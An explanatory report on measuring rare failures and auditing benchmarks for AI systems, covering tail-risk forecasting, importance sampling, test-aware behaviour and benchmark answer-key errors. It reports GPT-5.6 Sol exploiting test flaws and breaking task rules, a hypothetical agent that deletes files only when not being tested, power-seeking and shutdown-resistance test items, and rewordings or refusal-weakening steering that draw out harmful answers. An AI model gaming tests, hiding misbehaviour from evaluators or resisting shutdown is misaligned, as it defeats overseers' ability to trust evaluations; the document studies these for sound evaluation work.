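Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe. The years in the table are for a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

| What the fleet has to show with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
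|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if none occur during the test | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| Its own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

The first row uses the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without killing anyone. By the same rule, their death rate could still have been more than 200 times the human rate. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a fleet can produce useful evidence about them much sooner.

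*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that calculations like these rely on a bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This doesn't affect the first row, which uses the exact formula, and hardly affects the last, where the expected number of deaths is about 99. But it does matter for much safer fleets. For cars 90% safer than human drivers, the last row's formula gives only 70 million miles, which can't be right because even a fleet with no deaths would need 275 million.

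The argument is older than autonomous cars. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) complains that Kalra and Paddock do not mention work done almost 25 years earlier by two pairs of aerospace researchers, Butler and Finelli, and Littlewood and Strigini.

### Independent trials from the right population

Multiplying (1 − p) by itself n times is valid only if the trials are independent. Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts consists of 50 requests, each worded 20 ways, and all 20 wordings of a request always succeed or fail together. The test then contains only 50 independent trials, and the bound is about 6% instead of 0.3%.

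Failures in the field also tend to cluster. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 times that autonomous cars in California dropped out of self-driving mode between December 2017 and November 2019. If the events had been independent, the variance of the monthly counts would have about equalled their mean, after allowing for mileage and a steady trend. The variance was twice the mean for Waymo and three times the mean for Pony AI, but only about 1.1 times the mean for Cruise and Zoox. Waymo's rate seemed to be falling slightly, but when Pan and colleagues corrected for the extra variation, they could not distinguish the trend from no change.

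The trials must also come from the same distribution as real use. Suppose 1% of real requests are in a language that the test omits, and the chatbot fails on 10% of those. That makes 1,000 failures in a million uses, but the test could show none of them, however many requests the tester added. Kalra and Paddock's figures also apply only if the test miles have the same mixture of roads, weather and traffic as the miles customers will drive.

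### The probability of failure for each query

A query that gets a safe answer once may get a dangerous one in 1% of runs. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, therefore measure the probability that each query produces the behaviour being tested for. They use these probabilities to define three risks for n queries in real use.

| Risk | Definition |
|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The largest p among the n queries |
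| Behaviour frequency | The share of queries whose p is above a chosen threshold |
| Aggregate risk | The chance of at least one occurrence when each query gets one answer: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) |

Worst-query risk and aggregate risk can differ enormously. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, the worst-query risk is one in a million and no query exceeds a threshold of, say, 50%. But the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one query produces the behaviour, is 63%.

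To forecast the largest p, Jones and colleagues use *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Just as the average of many independent draws tends towards a bell curve, their maximum, suitably scaled, tends towards one of three other families of curve under fairly general conditions. One of these, the Gumbel family, is convenient because, far enough into the tail, the logarithm of the share of draws above a given value falls in a straight line as the value rises.

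Probabilities can't exceed 1, so the researchers first convert each p to a score with no upper limit:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Probabilities of 0.01%, 1% and 50% have scores of −2.2, −1.5 and 0.4. The straight-line relation is then:

ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast for n queries, they set the share to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert the result back to a probability.

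In an invented test of 1,000 queries, the highest p is 0.1% and the tenth highest is 0.01%, which correspond to shares of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. To keep the arithmetic short, the table extends a line through these two points instead of fitting one to all ten of the highest values.

| Queries | Largest probability expected |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% (from the test) |
| 1,000 | 0.1% (from the test) |
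| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

With one run per query, this test would very probably have found no failures, leaving the tester with only the rule of three. The probabilities also let the tester estimate how bad the worst query is likely to be at a larger scale. But the estimate depends on the line staying straight beyond the data. Jones and colleagues justify the Gumbel family partly by analogy with the steady improvement of language models as training grows, reasoning that sampling more queries resembles a longer search for a better one. The analogy makes the assumption plausible, but the forecasts still need to be checked against results.

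### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main check, Jones and colleagues used 19 kinds of hazardous technical information that a model should withhold. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each kind. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared the forecasts with results on much larger sets. The baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores in the test instead of a line to the ten highest.

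The table gives the average error in powers of ten. An error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of 10, an error of 1.7 by a factor of about 50, and an error of 2.4 by a factor of about 250.

| Forecast | Straight-line method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, from 1,000 test queries | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

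The straight-line forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. Many of these misses probably matter little, because both the forecast and the true probability were tiny. The average absolute error was under 2 percentage points.

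The direction of an error also matters, because an underestimate could persuade a developer to release an unsafe model. The straight-line method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Its accuracy depended heavily on the size of the test. With only 100 test queries, it was no better than the baseline at forecasting the worst of 10,000, presumably because the ten highest scores are then a tenth of the whole test, which is too large a share to represent the tail.

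In most of these experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one fixed sentence, or of a key word in it, directly from the model's word probabilities. However, a model can reveal the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they ran each query at least 100 times and counted the answers that contained the key word. The forecasts of worst-query risk had an average error of 0.17 powers of ten, and forecasts of whether any query would exceed 50% were right 75% of the time.

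They also applied the method to multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The queries were 100,000 sets of developer's instructions. The forecasts of the largest probability were wrong by 5 percentage points on average, against 12 for the baseline. When no instructions in the test had pushed the probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the errors were 14 points for the method and 18 for the baseline. A model's quiz answers may also be a poor guide to what it does when it can act.

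These are good results for forecasts that cover up to 1,000 times as many queries as the test. A forecast for a billion queries from a test of 1,000 would have to cover a million times as many. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far, but this is hard to check, and the forecasts have no margins of error. A developer could release the model in stages, forecasting the next tenfold increase in queries each time and comparing the forecast with what happened.

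### Estimating small probabilities with fewer runs

Measuring p by running the same query many times takes a lot of compute. If the true probability is 0.01%, 500 runs have only a 5% chance of producing the behaviour even once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much a few runs can miss. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without using tricks to get round the models' safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one answer to each. After 10,000 answers to each, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 18%.

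Their solution is *importance sampling*. They build an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, collect its answers, and give each harmful answer a weight to correct for the alteration:

estimated p = (1/k) × Σ P(answer under the original model) / P(answer under the altered model)

The sum covers the harmful answers among k samples. Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer 0.01% of the time and the altered one gives it 20% of the time. In 500 samples, the altered model gives it about 100 times, and each counts as 1/2,000, the ratio of the two rates. The estimate is (100 × 1/2,000) / 500, or 0.01%, which matches the original model's rate.

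Angell and colleagues alter the model by adjusting its internal activity while it writes, for example by weakening the pattern associated with refusing a request. If they weaken it too much, the altered model gives harmful answers that the original almost never would, so the weights used in the estimate vary widely and the estimate becomes unreliable. They search for the adjustment that gives the most stable estimates, and they can also switch back to the original model after the first few words. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer runs.

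Next, they tested whether estimates for some queries could predict the risk on others. They had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, which gave 7,725 queries, and put a random 30% in a test set. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with a harm probability of τ or less, then:

P(at least one of n new queries exceeds τ) = 1 − F(τ)^n

The predictions were close to the results for the other 70%. But the random split put some of the 25 wordings of nearly every request in each part, so almost all the "unseen queries" were new wordings of requests that were also in the first part, which made the test easier. The formula also can't predict anything worse than the test contained. If no test query exceeds τ, then F(τ) is 1 and the predicted risk is zero for any n.

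Jones and colleagues' fitted line extends beyond the worst test query, and Angell and colleagues suggest using their own estimates, which take less computation, as its input. That would replace the fixed sentences with a direct measure of harm, though nobody has yet shown how accurate the combination is. The combination would also require access to the model's weights, which most outside testers don't have. If the language model that judges the answers wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, the estimates can't get much below 0.1%, however rare real harm is.

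### Attackers, recognisable tests and rare disasters

People who want a harmful answer change their queries when they fail, so those queries are not random. Angell and colleagues' rewordings show how much this could matter, although the model that wrote them was not trying to defeat any safeguards. The model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request, but a 19% chance with one rewording of it. In a sample of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer within 100 runs to 11% of the originals, but to 61% when the researchers used the most harmful of each request's 25 wordings.

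Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts do not cover users who adapt. A tester can instead search for the worst query, as an attacker would. Jones and colleagues warn that such a search may find failures too rare to occur in practice, or miss common ones by trying the wrong kind of attack. A forecast from random queries is therefore more useful for accidents in ordinary use, while a search for the worst query is more useful for deliberate attacks.

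Neither the rule of three nor the forecasts would work for a system that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes files in 1% of real jobs but never in jobs that look like tests. After 1,000 clean test jobs, the rule of three gives a bound of 0.3%, which is too low. After a million, the bound is 0.0003%, so more testing makes the tester more confident in a wrong answer. Measuring p for each query would not help, because p is zero on the test queries. Jones and colleagues recommend drawing test queries from past usage or a small trial release so that they represent real use. This would also give the system fewer clues that it was being tested.

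Even a correct failure rate doesn't measure how much harm each failure does. Pan and colleagues write that agents' failures often have heavy-tailed severity, meaning that most are harmless and a few are catastrophic. They cite no data for this, but it is reasonable to expect of an agent that can spend money or delete files. Suppose 999 failures in 1,000 cost £10 each and the other costs £1 million. The average cost is about £1,010. A tester who has seen 100 failures has about a 90% chance of having seen none of the £1 million ones, and would then estimate the average at £10. A severity-weighted safety score calculated from those 100 failures would understate the harm for the same reason.

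### Guarantees for a specified set of inputs

A formal guarantee is a proof that a system meets a requirement for every input in a specified set. It doesn't depend on a sample or on how often each input occurs, so it holds even if an attacker chooses the inputs from that set.

A simple method is to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose part of a controller computes 2u − v from two sensor readings, where u is between 0.9 and 1.1 and v is between 0.4 and 0.6. The smallest possible result is 2 × 0.9 − 0.6, or 1.2. If the requirement is that the result stays above 1, this calculation proves it for infinitely many pairs of readings. For a neural network, an engineer carries the ranges through layer by layer. The ranges tend to widen because the calculation assumes that every quantity can take its worst value at once. In a large network, the final range is often too wide to prove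 the requirement.

Proofs of this kind are feasible now for small networks with a few numerical inputs, such as experimental controllers that help aircraft avoid collisions, and for image classifiers when the permitted pixel changes are tiny. It is not feasible to prove that a large language model will never give a dangerous answer, because the network is too big and nobody has a mathematical definition of a dangerous answer or of the set of all requests people might make.

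For agents, it is more practical to guarantee the limits around the model. Pan and colleagues recommend passing every tool call through an independent check that the agent cannot disable or alter, with fixed rules to block clearly prohibited actions. Suppose the check rejects any refund above £100 and any refund that would take the day's total above £5,000. If the check works as designed and the agent has no other way to pay, the company cannot lose more than £5,000 a day in refunds, whatever the model writes. The agent could still send every refund to the wrong customer.

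## How checking the records changes the scores

Averages, extremes and curves all start from a verdict on each run, which a program gives in most tests of agents. Kirgis and colleagues argue that nobody should trust the resulting scores until someone has checked the records of the runs. They consider the objection that an agent which reaches the goal by an unexpected route has still reached it. This dispute matters most when reading the records changes a score by more than the differences people rely on, and several audits have found changes that large.

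### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50% time horizon. Sol often exploited flaws in the tests or broke the rules of the task. METR detected this more often than with any other public model it had run in the same harness, so the estimate depended on how METR treated those runs.

| Treatment of rule-breaking runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
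|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The longest horizon is about 24 times the shortest. At the pace in METR's first analysis, a doubling every seven months, that difference equals more than two and a half years of progress.

Dropping the disputed runs discards the data that matter most. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks that each take people 16 hours. It breaks the rules on six, solves three honestly and fails one. Its success rate is 30% if the six count as failures and 90% if they count as successes. Dropping them gives 75%, but that figure is based on only four tasks. Those four may also be unrepresentative, since an agent might break the rules mainly on tasks it can't solve honestly.

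For Sol, dropping the runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. Without that data, the estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

The other two treatments give rough limits for what Sol could have done honestly, because they assume that it would have failed all of the disputed tasks or solved all of them. Any rule-breaking that METR missed would inflate all three figures. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.)

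Sol's rank also depends on how cheating is counted. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, the figure if any success counts, it would be far ahead of both. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a test is meant to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, and a success that depends on a flaw in the test is poor evidence of that. This seems right for a time horizon, which readers take as a measure of how much work an agent can do.

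### A collapse in puzzle solving

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple plotted the success of reasoning models against the size of four kinds of puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. The models solved small versions, but their success rate fell to almost zero at around eight disks. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, with rules about who may be left with whom. The models failed at much smaller sizes of this puzzle. The researchers concluded that the models' reasoning did not generalise beyond a certain complexity.

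Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, blamed the test. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet the scoring program marked every attempt at those puzzles as a failure. Some Tower of Hanoi answers were also too long for the models' limit of 64,000 tokens. At ten tokens per move, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens, but 13 need about 82,000. In a separate replication, a model wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long", which a reader would notice but a program would score as a failure. Lawsen also asked several models for a short computer program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one, although Lawsen admits running too few trials to draw firm conclusions.

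Including unsolvable puzzles was a plain error, but the output limit explains less of the models' failure. Lawsen concedes that most models' accuracy collapsed before nine disks, when a full answer would have taken only about 5,000 tokens, and suggests that the models cut their answers short. Two of Shojaee and colleagues' results are hard to explain this way. The models did no better at the Tower of Hanoi when the prompt included the algorithm, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Writing a program is also a different task from carrying out its steps without a mistake.

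Scoring each solution as entirely right or wrong makes any collapse look more sudden. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it will complete the 31 moves for five disks in 73% of attempts, the 255 moves for eight disks in 8%, and the 1,023 moves for ten disks in fewer than one in 10,000. But the scoring can't be the whole explanation. With a constant error rate, the first error would come at about the same move however many disks there were, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error at around move 100 with ten disks but before move 50 with twelve.

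Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both explanations on another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten attempts at each puzzle. They asked for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that answer length was not an obstacle, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. When they used only solvable versions of River Crossing, the model reliably moved 100 pairs with a boat that held four, but struggled with four or five pairs when the boat held three.

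The replication therefore supports Shojaee and colleagues on the Tower of Hanoi and Lawsen on River Crossing. It also shows that the number of pairs is a poor measure of River Crossing's difficulty, so removing the unsolvable puzzles alone would not have made that curve useful. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used only the Tower of Hanoi, because that puzzle has a solution for any number of disks. All these results come from models from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about newer ones.

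### Wrong answer keys in τ-bench

Scoring errors can distort extremes more than averages. Suppose a scoring program wrongly passes 5% of failed runs and wrongly fails 5% of successful ones, at random. On a task the agent always fails, its average score will be 5% instead of zero, but its pass@10 will be 40%. On a task it always completes, its average will be 95% instead of 100%, but its pass^10 will be 60%.

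An error in the answer key is worse for pass^k because it affects every run of the task. Kirgis and colleagues checked the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench and found problems in 25. They did this before learning of an earlier review, which had led Rabanser and colleagues to leave out 24 tasks. Of the 25, nine had expected actions that contradicted the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had faults in the database or the grading. Without these tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average below 2% on the removed tasks.

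The way Kirgis and colleagues searched for errors could explain part of the rise in scores. They started with tasks that nearly every agent failed, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. Removing such tasks raises scores even if nothing is wrong with them. For example, deleting levels 4 and 5 would raise the average of the invented System A from 60% to 93%. To guard against this, they hid each run's result from the language models that judged it, then checked every task by hand. The earlier review also found many of the same errors, which is further reassurance.

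*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a typical error in τ²-bench, a later version of the test. A customer cancels two reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost in total. The agent correctly adds $402 and $306 and answers $708, but the answer key requires $1,628, which includes the cancelled reservations. The run fails even though the agent took all the right actions. Other errors favour the agent. *Veritas* (2026) finds 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench in which the correct solution makes no change to the database, so the scorer can't tell a correct run from one in which the agent did nothing.

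Wrong keys also affect measures that seem unrelated to the key. Suppose an agent is 90% confident on every task and is right 90% of the time. If the key is wrong on 24 of 50 tasks and rejects every correct answer to them, the agent's measured success rate is 47%, and it appears overconfident by 43 points. Rabanser and colleagues found this effect in real agents. On the 26 clean tasks, accuracy rose and the agents' confidence matched their results better, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. One likely reason is that failing a wrongly keyed task every time counts as perfect consistency, so removing that task can lower an agent's average.

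### OpenAI's audits of two coding tests

SWE-Bench-Verified was supposed to be free of such errors. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 software faults and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked any error they reported.

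They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the automated checks required details that the problem description did not mention. One check, for example, passed only if a function had a particular name, so a correct repair that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the checks tested for features that the description did not include. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

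The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI picked because o3, a strong model, often failed them. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. Picking problems this way is efficient for finding checks that are too strict, but it would miss most checks that are too lenient, since those would mostly be among the 362 problems that o3 solved consistently.

Strict checks lower a model's score and memorised solutions raise it, so the net error is hard to predict. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description, and its written reasoning on one of them included details from the software's later release notes. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory. Suppose a model passes 400 of the 500 problems. If none of those passes are on the 82 flawed problems, its score on the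 other 418 is 96%, but if 31 of them are, its score is 88%.

OpenAI stopped reporting the earlier test and recommended SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken (27.4% of all 731). In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the test is broken. The figure could be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

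Models can pass some broken tasks here too. The best models passed 80.3% of the test, or about 587 tasks. A model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the lower count, or 105 by the higher, even if it passed every sound one. Some broken tasks have checks that accept incomplete repairs. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the test, and the AI agents that reviewed it did so in 4.1%.

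### What maintainers would accept

To find out how often automated checks are too lenient, someone has to examine the runs that pass. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) did this for SWE-Bench-Verified. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, from three of the test's twelve projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models from 2024 and 2025. Nearly all the changes had passed the automated checks. The maintainers were not told whether a person or a model had written them.

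The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68. A model with an approval rate of 34% therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below the automated ones, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The adjustment is uncertain because the 68% rate, based on 47 changes, has a standard error of about 7 points. METR's intervals do not include this uncertainty.

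Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the fault or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Whether to count that last group as failures depends on the reader's purpose. A forecaster who wants to know how many real faults an agent could fix without help should count them as failures. METR does not claim that the models could not satisfy a maintainer, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review.

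METR also found few signs that the checks were too strict. Maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the checks on 27 problems and found valid ones for only one problem. This result conflicts less with OpenAI's audit than it seems to. With one case in 27, the true rate could be as high as 19%. An overly strict check also lowers a model's score only when it rejects a correct repair, and the weaker models in METR's sample would have written fewer of those. Finally, METR asked whether a maintainer would accept a repair, whereas OpenAI asked whether it worked.

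### Costs, judgement and rankings

OpenAI's first audit required at least 828 individual reviews by engineers, and its second about 1,430. An evaluator with a fixed budget might learn more by spending it on extra tasks. Kirgis and colleagues answer that having a language model read each transcript a few times costs less than running an agent through more tasks, and that judging a finished run is easier than doing the task. But an audit replaces a fixed rule with judgements that another team might not reproduce. The totals from OpenAI's agents and engineers differed by 49 tasks, so they disagreed about at least that many, and maintainers rejected a third of the human-written code that their projects had accepted.

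Many comparisons between systems may also remain valid despite scoring errors. If a share f of the tasks is wrongly marked as failed for every system, a system with a true success rate of s scores (1 − f) × s. With f at 48%, true rates of 80% and 60% become 42% and 31%. The gap is smaller, but the order and the ratio are unchanged. METR accepts that benchmarks are useful for comparing models, but objects to reading a score as the share of real work a model can do.

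Checking the records can change the ranking when errors affect some systems more than others, for example because one model breaks the rules more often or has memorised more solutions. Sol's rank against Claude Mythos is the clearest case. METR's review of code is a less dramatic one. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly tied on the automated checks, passing 60, 61 and 63 of the 95 problems, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality. Checking can also change how much progress there appears to be between models. Claude Opus 4 passed nine more problems than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the share that maintainers would accept hardly rose.

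Reading the records can also reveal differences between agents with similar scores. On 13 of the sound τ-bench tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their pass^5 scores were similar.

The evidence on rankings is still limited. Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose for all agents on the clean τ-bench tasks. This suggests that many of the errors there were common to all agents, but the agents' order may still have changed. The gap METR found between yearly progress on the automated checks and with maintainers (9.6 points a year) is also uncertain. It shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the comparison includes only models that were the best of their time.

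A small random audit costs much less than a full one and can estimate how far a score is off:

corrected score = s × (1 − a) + (1 − s) × b

Here s is the automated score, a is the share of passes that should have been failures, and b is the share of failures that should have been passes. Suppose a system scores 60%, and people read 50 of its passes and 50 of its failures, chosen at random. They find 5 wrong passes and 10 wrong failures, so a is 10%, b is 20% and the corrected score is 62%. The average changes by only 2 points, but about 14% of the individual verdicts are wrong, so a curve or a list of typical failures based on them could be badly misleading. The corrected score has a margin of error of about 7 points either way from sampling the transcripts alone. That is precise enough to detect a gap like the one METR found with maintainers, but not to decide which of two models is better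 when their scores are 3 points apart.

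## Whether an evaluation report should lead with one number

Someone choosing an AI system for an office may have an afternoon to compare a dozen candidates. The US government has the same problem on a larger scale. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that the federal purchasing agency has enlisted NIST to help "select and interpret benchmarks" and to write checklists for other agencies. Developers also want a figure they can compare with their rivals', and few members of the public will read a technical appendix.

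Critics answer that a single figure leaves out what many of these readers need. In VentureBeat's *Rethinking AI benchmarks*, the researcher Ryan Burnell discusses the claim that ChatGPT scored in the 90th percentile on the American bar exam. The published result didn't show which questions the model got wrong, so a law firm couldn't tell whether the failures were in work it does every day.

### Two complaints and four proposals

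In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (*Science*, 2023), Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues complain that averages make it hard to predict how a system will do in a particular situation, and that researchers rarely publish the *instance-level results* (the score for every item on every run) that would let others make that prediction.

A system for breast cancer screening did better overall than six radiologists, but it missed several cancers that all six had found, and the researchers who tested it could not easily explain why. A hospital that saw only the overall score might replace its radiologists, but the breakdown would give it a reason to keep them alongside the system. Similarly, an image classifier seemed excellent at recognising ships and horses, but its average score did not show that it was relying on backgrounds and on watermarks in the photographs.

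Burnell and colleagues propose that researchers:

- break results down by any feature that is known or suspected to affect performance, and explain how they calculated any average;
- design benchmarks that vary those features systematically, and label each item with them;
- publish every recorded result for each system on each item;
- publish the labels and other information about each item.

To encourage this, they suggest that journals ask for instance-level results, that funders require them, and that each set of results get an identifier so other researchers can cite it.

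They want breakdowns "instead of, or alongside" averages, so their position is compatible with a headline figure. The stronger part of their case is for publishing item scores with that figure, since readers can calculate the average from the scores but can't recover the scores from the average. If a tester published five runs per item for the invented systems A and B, with each item's level, readers could estimate the mean, pass@5 and the curve for each system.

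### How far practice has followed

Burnell and colleagues cite a 2018 study that found only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. At that time, the field had hardly begun to test large language models. They also mention an early exception, HELM, a broad benchmark of language models whose designers published results for every item.

The best recent evidence comes from *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which gathered about 102,000 reported results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The paper checked whether each report gave the settings that another team would need to repeat the test, such as the temperature and the prompt. It did not redo the 2018 count. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outside tester had both reported a result,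 the outside testers had given 16.6% of these settings and the developers had given none.

Documentation of the benchmarks themselves was also thin. The median benchmark had entries for 10.7% of the fields in Reuel and colleagues' scheme. That figure probably overstates the problem, because the scheme is ambitious and the software that fills it in uses a limited set of sources, so the information missing from a field may exist elsewhere.

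Two other findings weaken the main argument for a single number, that buyers can use it to compare systems. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so hardly any scores had been independently confirmed. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. These cases are few and may be unusual, since testers may be more likely to repeat a result they doubt. Even so, a buyer should not assume that two scores reported for the same benchmark are comparable.

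Missing results are another obstacle. The 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks make about 3.7 million possible pairs, and the 102,000 results cover less than 3% of them. Many of those pairs would be pointless to test, but a buyer comparing a dozen models may well find no benchmark with results for all of them.

### Objections to publishing everything

Some testers keep their questions secret because public ones can end up in models' training data. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI wrote for a NIST centre. Scale's head of policy says models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, and the company is holding the data back. Scale reports that the best models were about 67% accurate.

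The drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't check the answer key. Kirgis and colleagues could find faults in half of τ-bench's airline tasks only because they could read the tasks. If DualChem had similar faults, readers of the 67% figure couldn't discover them.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, recommends a compromise in which testers publish part of a test and hold back the rest. A model that does much better on the public part has probably seen it in training. However, the hidden part has to be large. Suppose a tester divides 1,000 items at random, and a model scores 80% on the public ones and 70% on the hidden ones. With 500 items in each part, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 5 points, so the 10-point gap is good evidence of contamination. With only 50 hidden items, the margin is 13 points, and the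 gap could easily be chance.

Evaluators can also publish the scores without the questions. A file with only each item's number, subject, difficulty level and result on each run would let readers draw a curve or make a paired comparison of two systems, but not check the answer key. It would give developers almost nothing to train on.

Confidentiality is a stronger objection when the content is dangerous or private. A transcript in which someone talks a model into explaining how to make a weapon is a set of instructions for anyone else who wants to try. The Canadian guidance suggests three levels of disclosure. The public would get enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes would get more under controls, and the developer would get the details it needs to fix the fault. This is sensible, but the public must then trust that others have read the most important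 evidence.

The objection about cost applies much more to transcripts and labels than to scores. Bjarnason and colleagues' 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench-Verified produced more than 25 billion tokens of text, but the 60,000 pass-or-fail results, at one bit each, would fit in 7.5 kilobytes. Labelling the items and cleaning the data take most of the work. Burnell and colleagues accept that evaluators must weigh that work against the harm a failure could do.

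Publishing many results also lets people pick the ones they like. Suppose a developer tests its own model and an equally good rival on 30 independent benchmarks. The chance that its model will have a statistically significant lead on at least one, at the usual 5% level, is about 53%. The developer can put that benchmark in its announcement, and a critic can cite one on which the model happened to lose.

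Burnell and colleagues recommend naming the important features in advance and correcting for the number of comparisons. With a standard correction for 30 comparisons, a lead must be about 60% larger to count as significant than it would in a single comparison, so the test will miss some real differences. The best argument for leading with one number is that if the evaluator chooses the measure before running the test, neither the developer nor its critics can choose a more convenient one afterwards.

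### Matching the summary to the decision

Which number should come first depends on what the reader has to decide. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by a group of government bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to settle the purpose of a test first, because it affects every later choice, including how they report the results. The guide gives the example of software that screens job applicants. One employer may care most about not missing strong candidates, while another wants to filter out unqualified ones, so they need different scores from the same test.

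| Decision | Summary to lead with | Assumption it rests on | Error from using another |
|---|---|---|---|
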